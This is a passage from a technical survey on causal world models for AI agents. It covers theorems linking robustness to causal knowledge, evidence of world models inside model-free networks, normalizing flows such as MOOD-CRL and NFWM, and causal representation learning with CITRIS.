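Richens and Everitt argue that their result justifies causal representation learning, because any method that generalises across many environments must learn a causal model. A defender of ordinary training can reply that a robust standard network must already have learned the causal model, so it needs no separate graph. Both conclusions are valid, because the theorem concerns what information a robust agent has and places no conditions on how the agent acquired or stores it.

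That information does not have to be stored in a form that looks like a model. A huge table of the best decision under every possible intervention would satisfy the theorem, because someone could reconstruct the causal graph from it. The theorem also does not show whether a network with explicit masks would learn from less data than one without them, which is much of what advocates of causal structure claim.

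But the theorem does limit ordinary training. Richens and Everitt consider a classifier that must infer a label from features, such as a disease from a symptom. With enough records, it can learn how often the two occur together, but in general not which causes the other. The direction matters once conditions change. A drug that suppresses the symptom makes the disease rarer if the symptom causes the disease, but leaves it as common as before if the disease causes the symptom. No training algorithm can guarantee good decisions after such changes if its data fit both directions equally well. A designer who imposed a causal graph would also have to get the direction from another source. Even unlabelled data can help, because if the symptom becomes more common after an intervention that directly affects only the disease, the disease must influence the symptom.

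The theorem assumes that the agent is told which intervention has occurred. In one respect this makes the result stronger, because it also applies to agents that cope without being told. Such an agent could receive the information and ignore it, so it must have learned the causal model too. In practice, though, agents have to detect shifts themselves. A robot has to notice that the floor is icy as well as know what ice does, and the theorem covers only the second ability.

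The theorem also requires good performance under interventions on every variable in the environment. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to a smaller set of changes would reveal some causal knowledge, but not the full causal model. A self-driving car that is robust only to changes in road surface might therefore have learned little about how traffic lights affect other drivers.

### Decisions that change the environment

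Richens and Everitt assume that decisions leave the environment unchanged. This excludes most of reinforcement learning, where actions usually earn rewards by changing the state, which is called mediation. They expected their results to extend to mediation, since the assumption mainly simplifies their proofs. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) prove such an extension in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. They also apply it to environments with several agents and to sequences of decisions under partial observation, and identify conditions under which one robust agent is enough to recover the full causal model.

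A shorter paper, Ceriscioli and Mohan's *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), works through a small case. The agent's decision D changes X, and X may influence Y. (The paper describes the payoff as "D AND Y", but its calculation fits a payoff for making D equal to Y.) The experimenter holds X at 0 and finds that the agent chooses 0. She then forces Y to 1 with increasing probability, and the agent switches when that probability reaches 2/7. So

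(5/7) × P(Y = 0 | do(X = 0)) = 0.5,

and the unknown probability is 0.7. With X held at 1, the same procedure gives 0.1, which shows that X influences Y.

This algorithm does not recover how D changes X. In general, it skips the mechanism of every variable that the decision directly affects, and the user must specify those variables in advance. The direct effects of actions are a central part of any reinforcement learning agent's world model. The algorithm also assumes an optimal agent, and Ceriscioli and Mohan describe the extension to agents with some regret as work in progress.

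### Agents that pursue many goals

A related theorem keeps the environment fixed and changes the agent's goals. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) argue that an agent that achieves a wide range of goals over many steps must have an internal model of the world. For such agents, they dispute the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 proposal that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can emerge without internal representations of it.

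They consider an environment with finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe and reach from any other. The transition probabilities stay fixed. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between sequences, and its depth, n, is the largest number of subgoals in a sequence. For instance, a maintenance robot might have to repair a machine in several steps or else find an engineer. The agent's failure rate, δ, is how far its chance of success may fall below the best possible chance, as a share of that chance. If this limit holds for all goals up to depth n, an observer can estimate any transition probability P from the agent's choices with an error of at most

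√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For a transition with P = 0.5 and an agent that never fails, the error is at most 0.10 at depth 51 and about 0.03 at depth 501. Raising δ to 0.5 at depth 51 increases the limit only to 0.14, so even an unreliable agent must encode a good deal about the transition if it can pursue long goals. The limit is less informative for rare events. If P = 0.01, the limit for a perfect agent at depth 51 is about 0.02, twice the probability itself, so the theorem doesn't require this agent to represent the event as possible at all.

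The estimation method gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals, and the agent's first action shows which goal it is more likely to achieve. The method fails for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, because Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can choose optimally without its policy revealing anything about the transition probabilities.

The method was tested in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, on agents trained on logs of random behaviour. Agents trained on longer logs could handle deeper goals, and the average error of the reconstructed model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, yet the reconstructed models were still accurate on average. The assumptions may therefore be stricter than necessary, although results from a 20-state environment are weak evidence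 about large ones.

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. They think this favours designs with explicit world models, since every general agent has to learn a world model. Someone who prefers ordinary training could answer that the agent will therefore learn one even if its design doesn't include one. The theorem by Richens and colleagues cannot settle this disagreement, because it proves that the agent's policy encodes a model but not that the agent uses the model to plan.

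The encoded model is also not fully causal. Suppose the state has two variables, X and Y, and X influences Y within a single time step. The transition probabilities are generally just as consistent with Y influencing X. An agent with new goals in the same environment can plan perfectly without knowing the direction of influence, but an agent that faces an intervention on X needs to know it. Richens and colleagues infer that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. An agent that performs hundreds of unfamiliar tasks in one simulated kitchen may therefore still lack the causal knowledge to cope with changes in the kitchen's mechanisms.

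### Average performance and hidden variables

Both earlier theorems require good performance in every case, which no real agent achieves. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires only good performance on average. He calls his results selection theorems because they show which internal structures a performance requirement selects for. The results also cover agents that choose partly at random and environments with hidden variables.

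The argument depends on how much a wrong bet lowers the agent's success rate. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.8. Betting on it succeeds 80% of the time, and betting against it succeeds 20% of the time. If the agent bets against it with probability w, its success rate falls by 0.6w, which is a fraction 0.75w of the best possible rate. An agent that averages 3% below the best possible rate on such bets therefore makes the wrong bet only 4% of the time. When the odds are close to 50:50, a wrong bet barely lowers the success rate, so good performance is weak evidence of what the agent knows.

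Nayebi shows that if the agent observes the full state, its choices on a suitable set of bets approximately reveal the transition probabilities. These probabilities describe the effects of interventions if choosing an action amounts to intervening on it. Like Richens and colleagues' result, Nayebi's doesn't reveal causal links between variables within the same time step. It also doesn't generally determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

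Hidden variables make the reconstruction harder. An optimal agent makes the same bet on an event whether its probability is 0.6 or 0.9, so simple bets cannot distinguish the two. Nayebi has the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. Varying that chance reveals how likely the agent takes the event to be. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and no regret, the typical (root mean square) error is at most 0.05.

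He also proves that some agents must have memory. If two corridors look identical but one leads to a charging station and the other to a staircase, a robot that doesn't remember how it got there must treat them the same, so it will choose badly in at least one. An agent that can't tell such cases apart has higher regret when they make up a larger share of the evaluation. A model-free agent that does well on these cases must have learned something like the belief state that other designers build in.

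Nayebi stresses that the result depends on the tasks. No theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish situations that its goals never test. An agent evaluated only on dry roads can score perfectly without learning anything about ice. He also cites other 2026 extensions of the earlier theorems that still depend on fully observed environments or goals, by Khetarpal and colleagues, Harwood and colleagues, and Cifuentes.

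### What ordinary networks have learned

The theorems describe robust agents but don't show that ordinary training produces any, so the case also depends on experiments. In one well-known experiment, described by Richens and Everitt, Li and colleagues (2022) studied a language-model-style network that had learned only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Although the network was never given the board or the rules, its internal activations contained a representation of the board. When the researchers altered that representation, the predicted moves changed to suit the new board, even for boards outside the training distribution.

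An ordinary network can also handle changed causes by learning to experiment. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained agents to imitate an expert who first intervened on variables to discover their effects, then used the findings to reach a goal. The agents never acted for themselves during training. When they could act, they experimented in the same way, and discovered and used causal links that had never appeared in the training data. They had learned a procedure for finding the causal structure of a new environment, which partly answers the objection that, in practice, nobody tells an agent when its environment has changed.

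This early result doesn't show that any large log is enough. The expert's records contained deliberate interventions, and the agents could run their own experiments at test time. Such experiments aren't always safe, as when a driver on a motorway would have to test each pedal to find out whether the brakes have changed. In a more complex environment with high-dimensional observations, the agents also had help from natural-language explanations.

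Researchers have also found planning inside a model-free agent. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush and colleagues (2025) studied an agent with a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. The agent played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the agent's plans from its internal activations. For each square, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it.

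A probe can find information that the agent never uses, so Bush and colleagues also altered the activations to represent different plans, and the agent's behaviour changed to match. This is stronger evidence than a reconstruction from the agent's choices, because it shows that the internal plan influences behaviour. Extra computation before acting also helped the agent solve puzzles, as it would for a planner. The experiment shows that model-free training can produce internal predictions of what actions will lead to. But every Sokoban puzzle has the same rules, so it doesn't show whether those predictions would still be accurate if the rules changed, for example if boxes could slide.

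### Habits that create false correlations

Model-free agents can also learn false correlations from their own behaviour. In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this policy confounding. As an agent settles on a policy, it sees a narrower range of situations, and its habits can make an irrelevant observation seem to predict reward.

Suppose a robot sees a light at the entrance to a maze that is equally likely to be green or purple. Green means that the reward will be on the left at the far end, and purple means that it will be on the right. Two equally good routes lead there, and by chance the robot learns to take the upper route after green and the lower route after purple 99% of the time. Its network can then discard the color and have the robot turn left after the upper route and right after the lower one, which works 99% of the time. If a blocked passage forces the robot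 to take a route at random, the same rule works only half of the time.

The robot saw the light, so this doesn't contradict Schulte and Poupart's argument that an agent learning from its own actions has access to everything that influenced them. But the network may not keep that information. Once it loses the information, the light becomes a confounder for its later decisions, much as the bear was for the model in the forest example. Keeping the information would be enough to fix this, without a causal graph.

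Suau's *Breaking Habits* (2025) argues that a common part of model-free training already reduces the problem. Many algorithms adjust a policy using an advantage estimate, which is how much better an action turned out than the agent expected. In the maze, the robot expects a reward of 0.99 when it arrives by the upper route and turns left. In the 99% of cases where the light was green, it receives 1, so the advantage is 0.01. In the 1% where the light was purple, it receives nothing, so the advantage is −0.99. Weighted by frequency, the push towards turning left is 0.99 × 0.01 and the push away from it is 0.01 × 0.99. The rare failures therefore carry as much weight as the frequent successes, and the network can improve only by using the light to tell them apart. If the algorithm used raw rewards, the failures would contribute nothing, because their reward is zero.

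Suau reports experiments as well as analysis in which training with advantages improved performance away from the agent's usual paths. But the correction works only if the agent sometimes departs from its habit. If the robot always took the upper route after green and the lower route after purple, turning left on the upper route would never fail, every advantage would be zero, and training would not push the network to remember the light.

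## Normalizing flows as causal models of an environment

Most of the causal world models described so far predict a probability distribution for each variable from its causes. A normalizing flow can also recover the noise behind a particular observation, so it can be used to replay an event with one thing changed. Researchers have used flows as causal models for this reason and, more recently, as world models for agents. But a flow can fit its data perfectly and still have cause and effect backwards, so the causal information has to come from something other than the fit.

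### How a flow turns noise into data

A normalizing flow is invertible, so it can turn noise u into a data point x and turn x back into u. The noise follows a simple distribution, such as a standard normal. Each data point corresponds to exactly one noise value, so u has as many components as x.

Take a flow with one variable, x = 3 + 2u, where u is standard normal. To find the probability density at x = 5, we first invert the equation, which gives u = 1. The density of the noise there is about 0.242. But the flow stretches every interval of noise to twice its length and so spreads the same probability over twice the space. The density at x = 5 is therefore half as large, about 0.121. With many variables, and with T standing for the map from data to noise, the same calculation is the change-of-variables formula:

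log p(x) = log p_u(T(x)) + log |det J_T(x)|.

J_T(x) is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each noise component with respect to each data component. Its determinant measures how much T expands or shrinks volume near x. The formula is exact, so training can directly adjust the network to make the observed data as probable as possible.

For d variables, computing a determinant usually takes on the order of d³ operations. Autoregressive flows avoid this by ordering the variables and computing each noise component only from its own variable and the earlier ones. All the entries on one side of the Jacobian's diagonal are then zero, so the determinant is the product of the d diagonal entries. *Causal normalizing flows* (Javaloy, Sánchez-Martín and Valera, 2023) describes two parts in each layer. The conditioner, which can be any network, reads the earlier variables and sets the parameters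 of the transformer, which is unrelated to the architecture used in language models. The transformer is a strictly increasing function of the variable itself, so the layer is invertible.

### Replaying an event with one thing changed

An autoregressive flow has the same form as a structural causal model if each conditioner reads only a variable's direct causes instead of all the earlier variables. *Learning Robust Models Using The Principle of Independent Causal Mechanisms* (2020) uses this correspondence for a single mechanism, treating the inverse of a conditional flow as a structural equation. Zhou, Lu and Xu (2024), in *Causally Consistent Normalizing Flow*, set out how a complete model answers a counterfactual question:

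1. Invert the flow to find the noise behind the observation.
2. Replace the function for the chosen variable with its new value.
3. Run the model forward with the same noise.

Suppose that x1 = u1 and x2 = 2·x1 + u2, where u1 and u2 are independent standard normal variables. We observe x1 = 1 and x2 = 3, so u1 = 1 and u2 = 3 − 2·1 = 1. If x1 had been 2 in this case, u2 would still have been 1, so x2 would have been 2·2 + 1 = 5. For a new case under do(x1 = 2), u2 is drawn again and x2 is 4 on average, because the mean of u2 is 0.

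Recovering the noise makes this a counterfactual. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) argues that without well-calibrated inference about the noise, a supposed counterfactual is only ordinary conditional generation described in causal language. *Look Back* (2026) defines world models that predict how an observed transition would have differed under another action. It notes that the noise can remain uncertain when part of the transition is hidden. If two unseen gusts push a drone, its final position reveals their combined effect but not the strength of each. A flow recovers the noise exactly by assuming one noise variable for each observed variable.

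### Why likelihood does not choose the causal order

A second flow puts the same two variables in the opposite order:

x2 = √5·w, x1 = 0.4·x2 + √0.2·v,

where w and v are again independent standard normal variables. This flow produces exactly the same distribution of data. For the observation (1, 3), w is about 1.34 and v about −0.45. The squares of these two numbers add up to 2, as do the squares of the first flow's noise values, and both Jacobian determinants equal 1. The two flows therefore assign the observation the same density, and a little algebra shows that they agree at every other point too.

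They disagree about interventions. In the second flow, setting x1 replaces only the equation for x1, and x2 stays at 3.

| | Flow with x1 first | Flow with x2 first |
|---|---|---|
| Density of the observation (1, 3) | 0.059 | 0.059 |
| x2 in this case if x1 had been 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Average x2 in new cases under do(x1 = 2) | 4 | 0 |

More data of the same kind can't show which order is correct. The same problem arises with nonlinear equations, because autoregressive flows can approximate any distribution of continuous variables in either order. The order has to come from an assumption, an intervention or a separate discovery step. For example, an experimenter who set x1 to 2 a few dozen times would see whether x2 averaged 4 or 0.

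Time supplies much of the causal order in a world model, as it does in FOCUS. But a flow with the right order can still predict counterfactuals incorrectly if there is a confounder. In the earlier example of the expert, where A = U and Y = A + 2U + noise, a flow that sees only A and Y, in that order, learns Y = 3A + noise and fits the logs perfectly. Suppose the expert chose A = 2 and Y was 6. The flow recovers a noise value of 0 and predicts that A = 1 would have given Y = 3. But U was 2 and would have stayed at 2, so Y would have been 1 + 4 = 5.

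### What a correct order guarantees

Javaloy and colleagues prove that a flow can recover a causal model from observational data under assumptions that exclude these failures. The user must supply at least the causal order. The equations must be invertible and smooth, the graph must contain no feedback loops, and the noise variables must be independent of one another, which rules out hidden confounders. Under these assumptions, any two models that produce the same data distribution differ only in how they label each noise variable's values.

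Relabelling the noise in this way does not change the flow's counterfactual predictions. Suppose the true equation is x2 = 2·x1 + u2, but the flow learns x2 = 2·x1 + u2/10, with noise values ten times as large. For the observation (1, 3), it would recover a noise value of 10 instead of 1. Keeping that value and setting x1 = 2 would still give x2 = 5, as in the true equation.

In principle, the causal order is enough to recover the graph. A flow that matched the distribution perfectly would show no direct dependence wherever the true graph has no arrow. With limited data and imperfect training, a flow may keep false links, so Javaloy and colleagues also use any known part of the graph as a mask. They treat variables whose causal relations are unknown as a single block, and make discrete variables continuous by adding a random fraction between 0 and 1.

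The smoothness assumption is hard to check, even with experiments. For example, x2 might equal 2·x1 + u2 when x1 is at most 1.5, but 2·x1 − u2 when x1 is larger. Because u2 is as likely to be negative as positive, this model matches the original in all observational data and in every experiment on x1. Yet for the observation (1, 3), it implies that x2 would have been 4 − 1 = 3 if x1 had been 2. The smoothness assumption excludes this model because the effect of the noise flips suddenly at 1.5. An agent that only needs to predict the average result of its next action can ignore the difference between the two models.

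Masking each layer doesn't always enforce the causal graph when a flow has several layers. Add a third variable to the example, x3 = 3·x2 + u3, so that x1 influences x3 only through x2. The correct noise is u3 = x3 − 3·x2, which doesn't involve x1. But the first layer may already have replaced x2 with x2 − 2·x1. If the second layer uses that value to compute the noise for x3, the result depends on x1, even though each layer followed the mask. Zhou and colleagues say that earlier flows with a guaranteed graph avoided this by having no intermediate layers, which limited the distributions they could fit. Their own method sorts the variables into groups by causal order. Each layer transforms only one group and leaves the others unchanged, so the flow can have many layers without adding dependencies that aren't in the graph.

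### MOOD-CRL: a causal flow as a simulator

*Out-of-Distribution Adaptation in Offline RL* (Cho, How and Sun, 2024) introduces MOOD-CRL, a method that builds a causal flow into an agent that learns from a fixed log. Offline methods usually discourage the policy from straying beyond the logged data, where the model's predictions are unreliable, but this also limits how far the policy can improve on a poor log. Cho and colleagues instead train the policy in a learned simulator without penalizing unfamiliar states, hoping that causal structure will keep the predictions accurate there.

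Cho and colleagues write down MOOD-CRL's causal graph from known physics, such as the fact that a force changes velocity, instead of discovering it, and turn it into a mask for the flow. They argue that this is a mild requirement in robotics, where the basic physical relations are usually known. When those relations are unknown, they suggest running a causal discovery method first.

The flow's invertibility poses a problem. A flow's input and output must be the same size, but the state s and action a that go into a world model generally differ in size from the next state s′ and reward r that come out. MOOD-CRL gets round this by treating the whole transition as one data point:

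1. Train the masked flow on complete transitions, (s, a, s′, r).
2. For each one, make a perturbed transition, (s, a, s, 0), with the current state in place of the next state and zero in place of the reward.
3. Use the flow to convert both transitions into noise.
4. Train a second network to turn the noise of the perturbed transition into the noise of the true one.
5. To make a prediction, build the perturbed transition, convert it to noise, apply the second network and run the flow back to data.

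A standard model-free algorithm then trains the policy in this simulator. The flow computes the exact likelihood of each predicted transition, and a low value signals that the prediction is unreliable. The simulated episode ends if the log probability falls below a chosen threshold.

The graph constrains this system less than the name suggests. In the second network, every input can influence every output, so false links that the mask removes from the flow can return in step 4. The flow itself has five masked layers, which by Zhou and colleagues' argument could let indirect causes act as direct ones. The second network also isn't strictly necessary, because an autoregressive flow that puts s and a first in its order can hold them fixed, draw fresh noise for s′ and r, and run forward.

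Cho and colleagues' simulator predicts the outcome of taking an action in a given state, which is the interventional question that other causal world models also address. They describe the method as counterfactual reasoning, but the simulator never recovers the noise from a past event and replays that event with a different action.

### How well MOOD-CRL worked

The first experiment used FrozenLake, a 15-by-15 grid of squares numbered 0 to 224. The agent moves left, right, up or down, and stays in place if it hits an obstacle or the edge. Cho and colleagues trained on moves from squares 45 to 224 and tested on the top three rows, squares 0 to 44. MOOD-CRL predicted the unseen moves with much less error than an ordinary network. Its errors came from upward moves in the top row, where nothing in the training data indicated that the grid would end.

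This test provides little evidence about whether the graph helps. The state is a single number, and both the state and the action influence the next state, so a mask had no false link to remove. MOOD-CRL also had the advantage that its perturbed transition already contained the current square in place of the next one, so the model only had to learn the change, such as subtracting 15 to move up. An ordinary network given the same starting point might have done as well.

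The main experiments used four simulated control tasks. The smallest, balancing a pole on a cart, has four state variables and one action variable. In the others, a one-legged, a two-legged and a cheetah-like robot learn to move forward, with up to 17 state variables and six action variables. The log came from the first 2,000 episodes of an agent trained with REINFORCE, a basic model-free algorithm. A second log of the same size came from episodes 2,000 to 3,000, when that agent had improved. The researchers trained policies in each learned simulator using REINFORCE or PPO, a more advanced algorithm. They compared MOOD-CRL with four other methods:

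- OptiDICE, a model-free method that learns a policy directly from the log.
- An ordinary network that predicts the next state and reward.
- MOPO, which also uses an unstructured world model but lowers the reward where its predictions are uncertain.
- MOOD-RL, the same flow-based system as MOOD-CRL without the causal graph.

Cho and colleagues report the results as learning curves averaged over five runs, without a table of final scores. MOOD-CRL's curve stayed close to that of an agent that could practise in the real simulator, or to the lower edge of that agent's range. MOPO did poorly with REINFORCE and better with PPO, but never matched MOOD-CRL. On the cheetah task, MOPO did worse than the ordinary network. OptiDICE generally did worse than the methods with world models. With the better log, MOPO and the ordinary network barely improved on three of the four tasks, while MOOD-CRL and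 MOOD-RL learned steadily.

Only the comparison with MOOD-RL isolates the effect of the graph, and MOOD-CRL's advantage there was much less clear. Cho and colleagues call MOOD-RL competitive on all four tasks and credit the flow-based design that the two systems share. Most of MOOD-CRL's lead over the other baselines may therefore come from that design rather than from causality. On the cheetah task with PPO and the weaker log, MOOD-CRL outperformed the agent trained in the real simulator, which Cho and colleagues attribute to small prediction errors that happened to help.

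*Out of Distribution Adaptation in Offline RL via Causal Normalizing Flows* (*Mathematics*, 2025) revises the same work and uses the same tasks and baselines, so it isn't an independent replication. It adds that offline studies typically pair their models with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that handles distribution shift better than REINFORCE or PPO. Using REINFORCE or PPO instead exposes errors in each world model more directly, but also means that the experiments didn't test MOPO in its usual form. The article acknowledges that the method has no theoretical guarantee and needs more computation as the number of variables grows.

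The paper also claims that other causal models, including causal Bayesian networks, can't give the exact likelihoods needed to stop bad simulations. This is too strong. Any causal model with an explicit probability for each variable given its causes yields the exact probability of a fully observed transition, as the product of those probabilities. A flow's advantage is that it gives each distribution a flexible shape.

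In all four control tasks, the physics stayed the same between training and testing. Only the behaviour changed, with a better policy reaching states that were rare in the log. The experiments therefore don't test how a causal model performs when a mechanism changes.

### A flow with no causal graph

Li, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models*, use a flow without any causal structure. Their Normalizing-Flow World Model (NFWM) has an invertible encoder that turns an image o into a latent state z of the same size. A second network reads the recent latent states and actions and predicts a normal distribution for each number in the next latent state. Training maximizes the exact likelihood of the next image:

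log p(next o | history, actions) = log p(next z | history, actions) + log |det J(next o)|,

where J is the Jacobian of the encoder. The last term solves a common problem in learning latent states. A model that only had to predict its own latent state could succeed by mapping every image to the same point. Here, squeezing the images together makes the determinant shrink towards zero and so lowers the likelihood.

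NFWM is an unstructured world model. The coordinates of its latent state need not correspond to real variables such as positions or speeds. *Causal Component Analysis* (2023), by contrast, uses a flow as an encoder to recover hidden causal variables.

Li and colleagues' Teleport task tests whether predicting a distribution of outcomes helps an agent plan. The agent walks through a doorway that sends it to one of two places with equal probability, then tries to reach a goal. It must commit to 25 steps in advance, so if it plans for one destination, it will land at the other half the time. NFWM succeeded in 37.3% of cases, compared with 11.3% for LeWM and 33.3% for SMWM, two world models that predict a single future. Those two models initially predicted positions between the two destinations, where the agent never lands. NFWM's lead over SMWM is small relative to the variation between training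 runs (standard deviations of 2.3 and 4.6 points). A slower version of NFWM that generates each image patch in turn reached 50%, but in only one run.

The expert data for Teleport was also confounded, because the expert saw where it had landed and then corrected its course. NFWM predicts the result of five actions at a time, so the later corrections in a block could reveal the destination. A model trained on these records alone might learn that the corrections determine where the agent lands. Li and colleagues weakened this false link by arranging 9,000 successful episodes in pairs, with one episode for each destination, and adding 9,000 replays in which the agent landed in one place but carried out the actions meant for the other. They did this by intervening on the data, without giving the model a causal graph.

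In Flappy Bird, a player steers a bird through gaps between pipes by choosing when to flap. Li and colleagues trained NFWM on images and actions, froze it, and then trained small networks to predict reward and death from its internal features. A planner compared sequences of 40 actions, carried out the first action of the best sequence, and planned again. On ten levels absent from training, the planner reached the test's limit of 100 pipes every time.

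Two comparison models that predicted a single future used the same planner and kind of features but passed at most one pipe. Reading reward and death from their predicted latent states instead raised their best score only to two. In one example, all three models detected an imminent crash from the last real image before it. After six imagined steps towards the same crash, NFWM predicted a 97% chance of death, while the other two predicted 7% and 5%. The errors in those two models seem to have built up until their predicted states no longer matched the bird's position. But Li and colleagues trained each comparison model only once and didn't tune it, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

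Exact likelihood alone was not enough for every task. In Push-T, the agent pushes a block to match a picture of a goal, and the planner picks the actions whose predicted latent state is closest to that of the goal. NFWM's success rate was 86% with extra training to infer actions from successive latent states and 34% without it, in one run each. An invertible encoder keeps all the information in an image but doesn't ensure that the differences relevant to the task have the most effect on the distance between latent states. It also requires more computation. NFWM's latent state has 27,648 numbers, compared with 192 for LeWM, and planning one decision in Push-T takes about 10 seconds instead of 0.3.

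Li and colleagues don't test NFWM under changed physics, unfamiliar lighting or new kinds of obstacle. The Flappy Bird levels are new but follow the same rules as the training levels. The closest they come is a behaviour shift, as in the MOOD-CRL experiments. In the Atari game Boxing, a policy trained in NFWM's simulations had to act differently from the agents that produced the data. An unstructured flow worked well here. The policy began by imitating those agents, scoring between 8 and 11 in three runs, and ended between 68 and 87, compared with an average score of 25 in the logged data.

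### Separating the flow from the graph

The two lines of work suggest that a flow's practical advantages don't depend on causal structure. NFWM can represent several possible futures and learn its latent state by exact likelihood without a graph, and MOOD-RL also did well without one. A graph matters when the data don't determine the effect of an intervention, as in the example where x2 would have been either 5 or 3. It was less needed in the agent experiments because the order of events determined the direction from action to result, the control tasks kept the same physics, and the paired replays in Teleport largely removed the misleading correlation. A graph would help more if the log were confounded or a mechanism changed, but neither set of experiments measured its value in those conditions.

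## Recovering the true state from observations

A causal graph connects variables, which CDL, FOCUS, GRADER and MOOD-CRL receive in advance as positions, colours or speeds. A robot with a camera receives only pixels, so it has to work out the variables before it can learn how they influence one another. Researchers call this task causal representation learning. It is hard because a model can predict the future well while using the wrong variables.

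### Why good prediction does not identify the variables

Suppose a camera watches two carts on separate tracks. Let A and B be their distances from the centres of their tracks. At each step A shrinks to 90% of its value, B shrinks to 50%, and each cart receives a small random jolt. A network that compresses the images might store A and B. It might instead store their sum, S = A + B, and their difference, D = A − B. These contain the same information, so the network can reconstruct the same images from them and predict equally well, using

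next S = 0.7S + 0.2D + noise,
next D = 0.2S + 0.7D + noise.

Neither cart affects the other, but S and D seem to affect each other. Causal discovery on this code would draw two arrows between S and D that correspond to nothing on the tracks. The code also loses the modularity that makes causal models attractive. If someone adds a brake to the first track, so that A shrinks to 30% instead of 90%, only one number changes in a model of A and B, while all four change in a model of S and D, to 0.4, −0.1, −0.1 and 0.4.

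Variables are identifiable if the data and the model's assumptions determine them uniquely, apart from harmless differences such as their order or units. In *Weakly supervised causal representation learning*, Brehmer, de Haan and colleagues (2022) say that causal variables and a causal model cannot be learned from pixels with observational data alone. They prove that, under mild assumptions, both can be learned from pairs of observations from before and after random interventions, even if nobody records what the interventions were.

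A preference for sparsity, meaning few arrows between variables, can also help. In the cart example, it would favour A and B over S and D. But if A and B both shrank to 90% of their value at each step, S and D would too, with no arrows between them. If the jolts were also normally distributed with equal variances, nothing in the recordings would distinguish the two codes.

This ambiguity affects the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a popular design that predicts the latent state of a future or hidden observation instead of its pixels. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) cites a proof that, under a specific Gaussian model, a JEPA can recover the underlying variables up to an orthogonal transformation, meaning a rotation or reflection. S and D are such a transformation of A and B, apart from their scale. Recovering the variables this way is enough for accurate prediction but not for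 finding the causal graph.

### CITRIS: learning from known interventions

One way to resolve the ambiguity is to record which variables were intervened on. *CITRIS* (Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues, 2022) uses videos in which an intervention may occur at any step. The method is given the target of each intervention but not the value it set. An agent's action log could provide these targets if each action is known to affect a particular object.

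CITRIS uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses an image into a probability distribution over latent numbers and reconstructs the image from them. It learns the variables as follows:

1. Encode two successive images as latent numbers.
2. Assign each latent number to one causal variable or to a leftover group.
3. Predict the next value of each group from all the current latents, plus the record of interventions on that group's variable alone.
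4. Train the network to reconstruct the images and make these predictions accurate, while encouraging the leftover group to hold whatever the interventions do not affect.

The restriction in step 3 separates the variables. If CITRIS assigned S to the first cart, the model could use pushes on that cart to predict S, but not pushes on the second cart, which would cause jumps in S that it couldn't explain. Storing A alone gives better predictions. A small additional network, which learns to infer the intervention targets from the latents, further encourages this separation.

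In some environments, CITRIS can't separate two variables that always receive interventions together or never receive any, because several sets of variables fit equally well. Interventions may also affect only part of a variable. Lippe and colleagues give the example of a ball that can sit in either of two boxes, where an intervention moves it to the other box but leaves its position within the box unchanged. CITRIS can link the choice of box to the intervention, but it puts the position within the box in the leftover group. Lippe and colleagues call the affected part the minimal causal variable. This part often matters most to an agent, because the agent's actions can change it.

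CITRIS also assumes that each image determines the state. A single frame of the video game Pong doesn't show which way the ball is moving, so the researchers added the ball's velocity as an extra image channel. A robot would need to infer that velocity from several frames, and it could only maintain a belief state about objects hidden behind others.

A second version, CITRIS-NF, adds a normalizing flow. A VAE has to reconstruct the image and organise the latents at the same time, and it can lose small details. CITRIS-NF first trains an ordinary autoencoder only to reconstruct images. It then freezes that network and trains a flow to rearrange its latents into causal variables. The flow loses no information, so the original decoder still works. The autoencoder can also learn from videos without any interventions, so the method may need less interventional data.

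### What recovery scores measure

Researchers who generate their own images know the true variables and can check whether a method recovered them. The usual score is R², the share of a variable's variation that the latents can predict. It is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the variable's average. The latents may be in different units from the true variable, or represent a single variable with several numbers, so researchers often train a small decoder to predict the true variable from the latents before calculating the score.

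The decoder's R² depends on which latents it receives. With both S and D, it can calculate A = (S + D)/2 and reach an R² of 1, although each latent mixes the two carts' positions. With S alone, it reaches only 0.5 for each of A and B, assuming the positions are independent and have equal variance. Lippe and colleagues therefore train a separate decoder on each group of latents and report two averages. One is the R² for the variable the group should represent, which should be close to 1. The other is the highest R² for any other variable, which should be close to 0.

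The CITRIS paper tested its method on rendered scenes of an object under a coloured spotlight. The seven causal variables included the object's position, rotation and shape. At each step, each variable had a 10% chance of an intervention. The table gives the results when the object could have any of seven shapes.

| Method | R² for the intended variable | Highest R² for another variable |
|---|---|---|
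| SlowVAE | 0.61 | 0.23 |
| Adapted iVAE | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| CITRIS with a VAE | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| CITRIS-NF | 0.98 | 0.04 |

SlowVAE assumes that the variables are independent, which was false here. The adapted iVAE is a closer comparison because it also received the intervention targets. It differed from CITRIS mainly in not restricting each group of latents to one variable's intervention target. When the researchers trained CITRIS-NF on five shapes and tested it on two others, its R² for the intended variable fell only from 0.98 to 0.94, but its R² for other variables rose from 0.05 to 0.15.

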